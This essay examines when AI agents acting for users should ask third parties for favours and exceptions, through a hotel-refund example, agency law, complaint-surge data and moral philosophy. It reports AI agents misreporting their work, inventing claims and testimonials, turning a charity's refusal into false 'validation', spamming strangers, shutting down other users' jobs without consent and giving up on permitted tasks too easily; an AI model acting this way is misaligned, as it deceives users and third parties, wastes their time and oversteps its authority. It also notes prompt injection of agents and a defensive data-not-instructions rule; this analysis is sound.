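# When AI agents should ask third parties for favours and exceptions

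## What happens when an AI agent asks an outsider for a favour?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions for someone, called its user. It sends emails, fills in forms, books rooms and makes phone calls. Much of this work involves third parties, which are people or organisations that the agent deals with but that have not engaged it, such as a hotel clerk, a tax official or a shop. Agents often ask third parties for things the user has a right to, but they also ask for things the user has no right to, which the third party may give or refuse. People have mostly unwritten manners for the second kind of request, and it is an open question how far those manners fit software. The question has practical importance because in 2026 Meta and SpaceXAI both began selling agents that phone businesses.

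While a chatbot can help someone word an email, an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user would want to reply, and send it, as Ortutay (2026) explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*.

### One hotel room

In an invented case, a user books a hotel room for $240 at a non-refundable rate. Shortly before the stay, the user's parent falls ill, the user cancels, and the hotel keeps the money. The user tells the agent to try to get it back.

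The agent first checks the booking terms for anything that would oblige the hotel to pay, such as a clause on medical emergencies or a cancellation window that is still open. Suppose it finds nothing. The room was cheap because the rate was non-refundable, and the user accepted that when booking.

So the agent needs to find a person with discretion, meaning the authority to make an exception to the terms, and this may take some work. If the booking went through a travel website, the website may hold the money while the hotel has the authority to release it. A night clerk may be able to waive a charge, or may only be able to leave a note for the manager.

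The agent then makes contact. Pine, which sells this kind of service, described the routine on its website in May 2026. The agent dials, works through the phone menu and waits on hold. When a human answers, it explains the problem, presents the relevant information and negotiates. In the hotel case, it gives the user's name and booking number, mentions the sick parent, and asks whether the hotel would waive the $240. The parent's illness is the main argument for the waiver, and the clerk can't easily check it. The agent may have only the user's word for it.

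The clerk might agree, refuse, offer a credit towards a later stay, or leave the request undecided by telling the agent to write to another department. If the clerk offers a credit, the agent must decide whether to accept it for the user or go back and ask.

Last, the agent reports to the user, but agents can misreport what they have done. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the running session. A user who hears that "the hotel agreed" therefore has reason to want the clerk's name and a confirmation number.

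### How the law arranges the three parties

In American agency law, which is mostly court-made and predates software, the person who wants something done is the principal, the person who does it is the agent, and everyone they deal with is a third party. Under the standard definition, given in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and care. In return, the principal bears the consequences of what the agent does within its authority, including, as Cheong and colleagues point out, the agent's mistakes and judgment calls the principal would not have made.

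Authority extends beyond the literal instruction. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant chooses a $150 courier when the post would have cost $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, but the assistant has what lawyers call implied authority to use one, because the assistant could reasonably believe the boss would accept the expense.

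By the same test, an instruction to try to recover $240 plausibly covers phoning the hotel, giving the booking number and mentioning that a parent is ill. It is much less clear whether it covers describing the parent's diagnosis or promising that the user will stay at the hotel in spring. A user can remove the doubt by agreeing a scope of autonomy in advance, meaning limits on what the agent may do, spend, say and promise without asking again.

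Who is bound by a contract made through an agent depends on what the third party knows. If the third party knows that the agent is acting for someone, and for whom, a contract the agent makes with authority binds the principal and the third party but not the agent. If the agent hides the principal's identity or existence, the agent is liable on the contract too. The reasoning is that people need to know whom they are dealing with to judge a deal. A hotel clerk will nearly always know, because the booking has a name on it, but a stranger who receives an email asking for advice may not.

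None of this makes an AI agent an agent in the legal sense. Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot consent to a relationship and does not fear penalties as a person does. Cheong and colleagues add that agency law is designed for one principal directing one agent, whereas an AI agent's actions are shaped by the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the application and the user. A human assistant who told the clerk about an invented sick parent would be personally liable for the misrepresentation, even while working for someone else. An AI system has no assets to pay with and no reputation to lose, so some person or company behind it has to be responsible.

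Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law works better as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet than as a set of rules to apply directly to software. That seems right, and the three-party picture is worth keeping for that purpose because it includes the clerk, who is missing from computer science's usual account of an agent pursuing an objective.

### Entitlement, exception and favour

What an agent asks for can stand in three different relations to the rules.

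An entitlement is something the third party already owes the user under a law, a contract or a published policy. When an airline cancels a flight and the passenger decides not to travel, US law requires the airline to refund the fare. An agent that phones for that refund is claiming money the airline owes, even if it asks politely.

An exception is a departure from a rule that someone has the authority, but no duty, to grant. For example, a bank may let its staff waive a late fee for a customer who asks. The customer did pay late, so the bank does nothing wrong if it keeps the money.

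A favour is help that no rule requires, and the giver may refuse it without explaining why. For example, someone who restores old bicycles might answer a stranger's email about a seized gear hub for free, or might not reply.

Claiming an entitlement, asking for an exception and asking for a favour can sound identical on the phone. "Could you take the $240 off, please?" is a claim to an entitlement if the hotel's published policy promises refunds for family medical emergencies. If the policy has no such clause but the clerk may waive charges, the caller is asking for an exception. If the clerk can't waive charges but could spend a break tracking down the manager who can, a caller who presses on is asking the clerk for a personal favour as well as asking the hotel for an exception. Tone is not much help in telling these apart, since polite people often phrase a claim as a request, and pushy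 people may demand a favour as if it were owed to them.

Whether an agent is asking for an entitlement or an exception depends on the rules and on who has authority, which the wording of the request doesn't reveal. One side may know these better than the other. The agent may have read the hotel's full terms when the clerk has not, or the clerk may know of an unwritten practice that the terms don't mention. The distinction matters when the hotel refuses, because refusing an entitlement breaks its word, while refusing an exception only applies the deal the user agreed to.

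### What the products do in late 2026

Software that haggles has existed for a decade. Fortune (2016) reported on a bot from the startup Trim that contacted customer service at Comcast, the only cable company it worked with, and argued for a lower bill. After about a week of testing with roughly 200 users, it had lowered bills 70% of the time, by $10 on average. These were small exceptions, since Comcast didn't owe those customers a discount.

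Current products are general-purpose. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presented Grok Bot in August as a team of always-on agents with a computer of their own. It now makes phone calls, and according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026), it navigates phone menus, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments. Meta's agent, Muse, launched in September, and calling became available to all its paying US subscribers in November. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) lists appointments, reservations and waiting on hold among the uses. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) adds insurers and cable companies to the businesses Muse can call, and compares Muse with its rivals. Google's Call for Me, available on certain Pixel phones in the US, dials from the owner's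 number and lets the owner take over mid-call. Anthropic's Claude can make calls only through other companies' add-ons.

Some of what these agents recover was probably already owed to the user. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, from November 2026, describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach and mother of twins in San Francisco, whose agent handles her returns to the online marketplaces Poshmark and Etsy. She used to let such returns go because they were annoying. The agent got her $250 back, and it also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she said saved her about 40 minutes. If the returns fell within the sellers' policies, she was entitled to the $250 and would otherwise have given it up. She is only one satisfied user, but her case is a good example of an agent being useful without wronging anyone. Bill negotiation is different, though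 vendors sell it together with this kind of help. Pine, for example, offers to cancel subscriptions, dispute charges and negotiate lower rates.

An agent can also get what it asks for and still create a problem for its user. CBS News reported that one man's agent won him a coveted place at an annual gathering of powerbrokers, for a $30,000 fee he could not afford. The founder of Tasklet, the company behind the bot, said such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict.

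The *Grok Bot Terms* from Cursor, whose subscribers can also use Grok Bot, make the customer "the caller of record and solely responsible" for every call. Customers may phone only people who have agreed to hear from them, though Cursor does not specify whether a hotel agrees by printing its number on a website. They may not use calls for marketing or harassment, or switch off the notice that a virtual assistant is calling. If a call leads to a legal claim against the provider, the customer must cover it. Customers also agree to receive calls from other people's Grok Bots, which most will not expect and which makes them potential third parties themselves.

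Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for more than agency law would. Under agency law, a principal must honour a contract only if the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to make it. Under Cursor's terms, the customer takes responsibility even for actions they neither intended nor authorised, and the provider accepts liability only for harm it directly causes through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These terms apply between the customer and the provider and do not bind the hotel, which never signed them.

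Cursor also expects customers to arrange "appropriate human review" before the agent communicates with outsiders, makes legal commitments or materially affects third parties. That would cover any call to a hotel clerk. SpaceXAI markets the bots as finishing jobs end to end and returning only when they need approval, so the amount of human review depends largely on how the user has set the approvals. The company's Grok assistant has stricter controls. *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reports that the user approves each call before it starts, follows a live transcript, and can join in or hang up.

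Some users write their own limits. On SpaceXAI's *Grok Customer Support* page, one user published a ready-made bot for service calls. Its instructions set a scope of autonomy by forbidding any payment, cancellation, plan change or new commitment until the user confirms in the chat. They also require the bot to treat whatever the other side says as data, never as instructions. Someone might want that rule because, as Cheong and colleagues explain, an AI agent processes all the text it receives in the same way, and outsiders have exploited this to make agents obey them.

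### How an agent's request differs from a person's

A human assistant could make the hotel call too, and so could the user. Three things set the agent's version apart.

Asking for a favour through an AI agent costs the user almost nothing. A Muse subscription starts at $20 a month, and Grok's calls carry no separate fee, though PYMNTS notes that long ones draw on a Grok Bot subscriber's weekly allowance. The user types a sentence instead of spending perhaps 40 minutes on hold, but the clerk's time costs as much as before. Some calls also involve a human caller's wages, since Meta used contractors to place some Muse calls in a test, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026).

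An AI agent feels no embarrassment about asking for a favour. Someone who rings a hotel to ask for money she agreed to forfeit tends to find it awkward, so she may apologise, ask once and drop it, or never ring. Nothing comparable restrains an agent calling for her, and she doesn't hear the clerk hesitate. She is still somewhat exposed, because her name is on the booking and Grok can now show her own number to whoever answers.

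One model also makes requests for millions of users. When a thousand guests phone their hotels themselves, each decides separately whether to ask for a favour, what to mention and when to give up. If they all leave the call to the same model, its developer has already made much of that decision for them, which affects every clerk the model speaks to.

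## Who pays when asking costs almost nothing?

A hotel that lets its clerks waive charges rarely has to decide who deserves a waiver, because most guests never ask. They don't know that a clerk can waive anything, they expect a no, or they would rather lose the money than plead with a stranger. Because the effort of asking limits requests, the hotel can be generous to the few who call without needing a written policy to ration waivers. When agents do the asking, most of that effort disappears, so it no longer limits requests.

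### Two hundred cancellations a month

Suppose a hotel has 200 late cancellations a month on non-refundable bookings of $240 each, for a total of $48,000 in charges. Ten of those guests call to ask for their money back, and the clerks agree to refund six. The refunds cost the hotel $1,440 a month, or 3% of the charges, and the ten calls take 100 minutes of staff time.

Now suppose most guests have an agent and 150 of them ask. At ten minutes a call, staff would spend 25 hours a month on these requests. If the clerks still granted 60% of them, 90 guests would get their money back and the hotel would give up $21,600, or 45% of the charges. To hold the cost at $1,440, the clerks would have to turn down 144 of the 150.

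At $20 an hour, the 25 hours cost the hotel $500, so nearly all of its expense comes from saying yes. By contrast, someone who answers strangers' emails for free mainly bears the request burden, meaning the time and attention a request takes from the person who receives it and the discomfort it causes them. The hotel's clerks bear some of this burden too, since they now hear fifteen times as many stories about sick parents.

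The $21,600 goes to 90 guests, some of whom have had a terrible month. How the hotel responds determines whether anyone besides the hotel ends up worse off.

The 60% is the least certain number here, because the original ten guests were unusual in taking the trouble to ring. If they rang because they had the best reasons, the other 140 have weaker ones and the clerks should grant fewer requests, though they will struggle to tell which ones to grant because an agent can present every case well. But the other 140 may have equally good reasons if the ten rang because they were confident and had a free afternoon. Much of the disagreement about agents and favours depends on which of these explanations is closer to the truth.

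### What the hotel does next

The simplest response is for head office to tell the clerks to stop waiving charges. The hotel then saves the whole $21,600, including the $1,440 it was giving away before agents arrived. The six guests a month who would have got help under the old arrangement now get nothing.

Something similar has happened in open-source software. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, used to pay people who reported security flaws. LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that curl ended the payments in January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. Careful researchers lost their reward too. Google has since paused its own open-source scheme because of automated submissions. According to ITPro, Google said the vast majority of these were invalid.

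The hotel could instead demand proof, such as a doctor's letter. This would stop some people from inventing a sick parent, but a user who may be sitting in a hospital would have to get the letter and share their parent's medical details with the hotel. Proof has also become easier to fake. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes people in Brazil trying to get disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, which the authorities now use AI tools to detect.

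Raising prices spreads the cost more thinly. If the hotel sells 4,000 non-refundable bookings a month, the extra $20,160 in waivers comes to about $5 a booking. Guests who turn up as planned pay it, as do guests who cancel and accept the charge. They are displaced parties, people absent from the exchange who lose if the request is granted. Some of them might think $5 a fair price for a good chance of a refund in an emergency, but the hotel probably already sells that protection as a refundable rate, and these guests chose not to buy it. If enough people get refunds on the non-refundable rate, the hotel has little reason to keep offering it.

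Finally, the hotel could refuse calls from agents. That hurts users who find it hard to phone for themselves, such as people who are deaf or work nights, and it mostly blocks agents that identify themselves. Grok Bot has to announce that a virtual assistant is calling, so its calls would be easy to block. Curl tried something similar before it stopped offering payments. According to LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, added a form on which people had to declare any use of AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He also tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account the next day.

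In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces an email that contains the same complaint from the agent's side. The sender, which described itself as an autonomous Claude agent, said that it disclosed it was an AI in everything it posted, but that websites blocked it just as they would a bot that didn't. Schneier conceded to a commenter that a person might have been behind the email. Either way, an agent that gains nothing by disclosing that it is an AI has a reason to hide it.

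Governments have already used versions of most of these responses. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand. Authorities added friction, such as fees or blocked submissions, in 14 of them, made small changes to the service in 13, and brought in their own AI tools in 21. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most surges, but they worry that friction is the quickest to introduce and that it shuts out poorer and less digitally skilled people first. A hotel can change its waiver policy with one memo, so it has even less reason than a government to wait for a better response.

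### What people have counted so far

Asking has become much easier and cheaper. A writer for Computer Weekly estimated that appealing against a council tax band takes one click and costs about 12p.

Schmitz and colleagues looked for the effects across 12 countries. From 2,288 candidate services, they kept the 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source had attributed a surge to AI. Officials made the connection in 58 of them. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half the cases showed both. In German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

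In nearly all of these surges, people used a chatbot to write something and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see agents navigating government websites on their own. Most of the requests were appeals, complaints and requests for information, which people often have a right to make. The surges are therefore fairly good evidence about how the volume of requests changes when writing them becomes easy, but weaker evidence about favours and exceptions.

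Complaints bodies are receiving many more complaints. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. The office attributes the increase partly to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help. Australia's financial complaints authority told Capital Brief that it had received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, and that consumers were using AI more often to write them.

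AI may not account for all of the rise in complaints and requests. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman rose by more than half between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) points to housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights as well as AI. Freedom of information requests to British public bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025. Local Government Lawyer suspects a link with AI but says the share of requests written with it is uncertain.

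The rise in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, is the most dramatic figure but may be the least informative. The bureau received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) notes that 88% of them concerned credit reporting, so the total mostly reflects what happened with one product. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes another cause, a TikTok scam that urged people to file complaints to collect a fictitious settlement. The scam had nothing to do with chatbots, though it accounted for only about 15,000 complaints in two months.

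Longer requests may be as much trouble as extra ones. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, reports that in a small sample at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, up to a third of replies to its initial assessments appeared to be largely AI-written. In extreme cases, paid representatives had answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. Caseworkers have to check these replies' legal claims, some of which are invented, and other people wait longer as a result. Harris, the service's chief operating officer, nevertheless says this is not yet a major operational issue for the sector. Wallace (2026), in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*, reports that the Welsh council has changed its complaints policy to deal with AI-written complaints.

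Some of the stories are more reliable than the figures in them. When a go-kart track was in danger of losing its lease, its supporters used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions. According to RadicalxChange, the operator boasted that these contained 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read. At an ordinary reading speed, 345,000 words take about 24 hours. Logging and answering thousands of submissions takes longer, but the 45-day figure seems exaggerated to help the campaign.

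### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment in which a non-profit called Sage gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. It started in April 2025 with four agents. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* later reported 27, running eight hours a day. Twice in late 2025, the agents wrote to large numbers of people who had never heard of them.

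Sage first told the agents in AI Village to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, made a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude models began promoting it to charities. When their goal changed to making a popular daily puzzle, they also emailed games journalists and podcast hosts. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

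One charity, Heifer International, spent staff time politely turning down two of the agents in separate replies. The agents then used its name to make their next requests more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and they exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Opus 4.1 was soon telling charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although Opus's own notes recorded the rejection. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials from teachers for the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with the same goals, sent seven emails, all truthful.

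The second episode began on 22 December 2025, when Sage asked the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, but in practice the agents mostly counted emails sent. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day, and the count of acts had reached 157 by Christmas Day. The account mentions one confirmed warm response, from someone who runs a chair-caning business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the account, which carries a warning about possible errors.

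On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which reveals emails that GitHub profiles hide. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's logs. The agent sent him six paragraphs of thanks about six minutes after finding the address. Pike responded in an obscene public post that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also received a thank-you email and replied "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

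Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and, soon afterwards, not to post code or comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, said that they probably should have changed the instructions during the poverty goal. He also thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, which is probably right, since 157 emails at a minute each come to less than three hours. But Pike's objections had little to do with lost time.

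Willison objects to letting agents write to strangers without human review, however accurate the emails are. He thinks a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. At first he thought Sage should simply have cut off the agents' email accounts, but he later realised that the agents also needed an instruction, because an agent with a web browser can open a new account elsewhere.

An ordinary user can cause something similar by accident. In early 2026, a software engineer gave an agent called OpenClaw access to his text messages. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The agent messaged the same people too often and messaged too many people, which are separate problems.

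### When everyone's agent wants the same thing

Many requests are for something that runs out, unlike a refund, which a hotel can in principle give every guest. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several users' agents draw on one limited resource. Its 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings: researchers' agents sharing a computing budget, programmers' agents trying to get code changes through a shared queue before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and a set of group food orders, restaurant reservations and trips. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent acting for everyone, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could send each other messages. They normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, using up to five recent models.

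Teams whose members could message each other still did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the computing-budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without, against 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also had more idle members, with the share of active Claude Sonnet 5 agents falling from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

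The clinic comes closest to a request for an exception. An urgent patient can be seen in time only if the clinic moves someone else's routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success only when the urgent patient got a slot by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. The figures for GPT-5.6-sol were 57% and 93%.

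In the clinic, the Claude agents failed more often by giving up too easily than by taking whatever they could for their own users. Opus 5 agents tended to book an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or the emergency department. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The instructions required every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, before ending the call, and to act on information that arrived through relatives.

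So separate agents can share a resource well if they all follow the same sensible rules. But the agents in the clinic could all see the same calendar, while the agents of 150 hotel guests know nothing about each other. Only the hotel sees all the requests. To limit itself to ten waivers a month and give them to the guests with the strongest reasons, it would have to collect the requests and compare them, which a clerk who decides each call as it comes in can't do.

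### Whom the hassle keeps out

Economists have a serious argument for making people go to some trouble to get help. They call it the theory of ordeals and usually trace it to a 1982 paper by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser. Someone handing out help often can't see who needs it most, but can make it tedious to get, so that people apply only if the help is worth more to them than the trouble. A two-hour queue for free food puts off most people who can easily afford lunch. The time spent queuing is wasted, so the ordeal is worthwhile only if it keeps out enough people who have little need of the help.

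At the invented hotel, a guest who asks has a 60% chance of getting $240, worth $144 on average. Forty minutes on hold costs someone who values their time at $30 an hour about $20. On those figures nearly all 200 guests should ring, but only ten do, so something other than time must be stopping the other 190. They may not know that clerks can waive charges, badly underestimate their chances, or hate asking. None of these reasons has much to do with whether a guest's parent is ill. If anything, a guest at a hospital bedside is less likely to wait on hold than one who simply changed his mind about the trip.

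Research on administrative burden, the difficulties people face in dealing with bureaucracy, gives a fuller account of what puts them off. Schmitz and colleagues follow a 2015 paper by Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey in dividing the burden into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. For the hotel guest, these would be finding out that waivers exist, getting through to the right person, and having to plead. An agent reduces all three. The theory of ordeals works best for compliance costs, because people can't decide whether a waiver is worth an hour on the phone if they have never heard of it.

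Behavioural economists call needless friction of this sort sludge, and organisations sometimes have reasons to leave it in place. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, burdens that reduce the number of claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. When agents help more people claim what they are owed, the budget comes under strain, but it is hard to blame the agents for this, because people who went without were already bearing that strain.

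The argument is less clear-cut for exceptions, because nobody owes the guest a waiver. Still, the old arrangement was hardly fair. All the waivers went to ten guests out of 200, partly because they were the sort of people who ask. Agents could give people who are busy, ill or shy the same chance. Harris says that AI already helps some vulnerable people, and some with neurodevelopmental conditions, to explain their complaints more clearly. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents are paid services. If mainly better-off guests have them, those guests get the extra waivers, and once the hotel becomes stricter, it refuses other guests' requests too.

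Totals don't show how good the additional requests are, but the European Ombudsman's figures give a rough hint. In 2024 the office opened 415 inquiries, about 18 for every 100 complaints it handled. In 2025 it handled 1,226 more complaints but opened only 77 more inquiries, about six for every 100 additional complaints. The new complaints may have been weaker, but an office with limited staff can open only so many inquiries however good the complaints are. AI also explains only part of the rise in complaints.

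### When cheap asking does more good than harm

It matters a great deal whether one person's success leaves someone else worse off. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by mySociety, a British charity that builds tools for dealing with government, separates requests by who benefits. A pothole report helps everyone who uses the road, and nobody else needs to report the pothole once the council has fixed it. A claim for a state benefit helps mainly the claimant. In a planning dispute one side wins only if the other loses, so when AI makes objections easy to write, both sides write more of them and neither gains. An agent's request for the last table at a restaurant is much more like a planning objection than a pothole report.

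The work of answering matters as well. A company with a simple online form can handle thousands of refund requests at little expense, while an open-source maintainer has to read every report in the evening, unpaid. Bad reports also do the maintainer more harm, because a false security report can take hours to disprove. Easy asking does more damage where effort was the only sign that someone meant what they wrote. A thank-you letter is the clearest example, since most of its value comes from someone taking the trouble to write it.

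The hotel falls somewhere in between. It can handle the calls, and the guests put off by the hassle are probably no less deserving than those who persist. But it can't easily check guests' stories, and it can stop granting waivers whenever it likes. Each agent can truthfully say that one waiver will make almost no difference, but if 150 agents ask on those grounds, they will end the practice. That is why it matters morally what would happen if everyone asked.

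The hotel might do better to replace some of its discretion with a rule. Suppose that 20 of the 200 cancellations each month follow a close relative's admission to hospital. If the hotel published a policy of refunding these guests when they sent a simple document, it would pay out $4,800 a month, more than the old $1,440 but far less than $21,600. Timid guests would be treated the same as bold ones, and their agents would be claiming an entitlement. Guests would lose out if they had a good reason that nobody thought to put in the policy, such as having to look after a neighbour's child. These guests used to depend on finding a sympathetic clerk.

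## When is it legitimate to ask for an exception?

If a guest wants a refund for a good reason that the hotel's policy doesn't cover, she can only ask for an exception, either herself or through an AI agent. Whether the agent should ask depends partly on how the request affects the person who receives it.

### What a request does

The philosopher David Enoch begins *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) with the example of a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read it until he asks you to.

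In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch returns to the example and compares requests with simpler ways of giving someone a reason. A friend who points out that a row would sour relations in your department shows you a reason you already had. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives you a reason to buy less, whether or not she means to. Someone who makes a request openly tries to give the hearer a reason, and wants the hearer to act on it partly because they were asked. If Enoch asks you to read a draft and you read it only because the head of department overheard and you want to keep her happy, his request hasn't worked as he intended. By the same reasoning, a clerk who waives a charge for fear of a bad review isn't really granting a request.

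Whether a request gives someone a reason to help also depends on who is asking. Enoch suggests that a complete stranger who asks you to read her draft may give you no reason at all to do it. An agent phoning a hotel is a stranger to the clerk, but it is calling on behalf of a customer, and most hotels think they have some reason to help their customers.

Philosophers disagree about how free the hearer is to refuse a request. Geoffrey Cupit argued in "How Requests (and Promises) Create Obligations" (1994) that a request can oblige the hearer to act. Lewis, in "The discretionary normativity of requests" (2018), holds that a request creates a reason the hearer may decline to act on. In his main example, Sioned is running for election and wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign. Ffion already knows this but hasn't offered, because the job would take her away from her work and family. When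 Sioned asks, Ffion gains a further reason to help, but she can still refuse without wronging Sioned.

Lewis's view fits exceptions better. If asking created a duty, every exception would become an entitlement as soon as someone asked for it. But polite wording doesn't settle whether the hearer is free to refuse. Lewis describes a mechanic who says "please" when she tells her apprentice to change the oil in a bus. He calls this a command because the apprentice would have to explain a refusal.

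A request burdens the person who hears it, even if they may refuse. *How Requests Create Reasons* gives the example of a stranger lost in the subway. You don't have to stop for every lost person you see, but once the stranger asks you for directions, you must either help or have a reason not to. A clerk who answers the phone is in much the same position. Turning down a guest whose mother is in hospital is unpleasant, even when the clerk is entitled to do it.

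Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, defends a simpler theory, which he admits almost nobody likes. On this theory, a request for the salt only tells you that someone wants it, and that want is your reason to pass it. This matters for agents because someone who waits forty minutes on hold for a refund shows that she cares about it, whereas an agent's call may show only that its user typed a sentence. If the user doesn't want the refund at all, the call misleads the clerk. Weltman discusses a similar case, in which someone accepts $5 to ask Val for a book he doesn't want. If Val doesn't know about the money, she will think she has a reason to give him the book.

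### Why rules leave room for exceptions

Aristotle gave the classic explanation of why rules need exceptions in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10). Laws use general terms, but some matters vary too much for any general statement to be right every time. When a law gives the wrong result because its wording is too simple, Aristotle thought a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. He called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

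A non-refundable rate protects a hotel against being left with an empty room. If the hotel resells the user's room an hour after the cancellation, it collects two payments for one night, which is more than that protection requires. An agent that asks whether the hotel resold the room may therefore have a better argument than one that mentions only the user's sick parent. The illness explains why the user cancelled, but the user got a discount for taking on that kind of risk.

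Aristotle also praised people who take less than the law would give them. This fits the case of the sick parent better, since the rule is working as intended and the hotel would be choosing not to insist on it. A hotel can be generous with its own money, but a tax official has less freedom because the money belongs to the public. A request to an official therefore needs a reason connected with the rule's purpose.

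In "Exceptions" (1991), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued that there is no logical difference between an exception to a rule and a limit built into the rule from the start. Which one we get depends largely on whether the language has a convenient word for the cases we want to cover. A hotel could refund the same guests by writing "no refunds, except when a close relative is in hospital" or by writing "no refunds for ordinary cancellations" and defining "ordinary" to exclude those cases.

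So a clerk who makes an exception for a good reason in effect changes the rule slightly, and the next guest with that reason can fairly expect the same treatment. Schauer was wary of giving officials too much of this power. If they may depart from a rule whenever they think it serves its purpose badly, they are not really following it, and nobody can rely on it.

Front-line staff make such changes all the time. The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These workers need discretion because people's situations are too varied for written instructions, but they have too many cases and too little time, so they develop shortcuts. Lipsky argued that their separate decisions add up to the policy the public experiences. If hotel clerks tend to say yes to callers who explain themselves well, the hotel has a policy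 of rewarding good explanations, though no manager chose it. Agents that explain everything well would disrupt that policy.

### Six conditions for asking

These arguments suggest that an agent may ask for an exception when:

1. the person it asks can grant the exception, or can pass the request to someone who can;
2. the reason sets the case apart from the ordinary ones that the rule's authors had in mind, or appeals to generosity that the third party is free to show;
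3. the third party could make the same exception for everyone with the same reason;
4. no displaced party loses something they were due;
5. the person asked can say no;
6. the user would approve of this request, including the way the agent makes it.

Pleading with a clerk who can't waive charges only puts her through the discomfort of refusing. Agents often won't know who has authority, though, so it is reasonable to start by asking, "Who could decide this?" The clerk must also be free to say no, because otherwise the agent is making a demand, even if it is polite.

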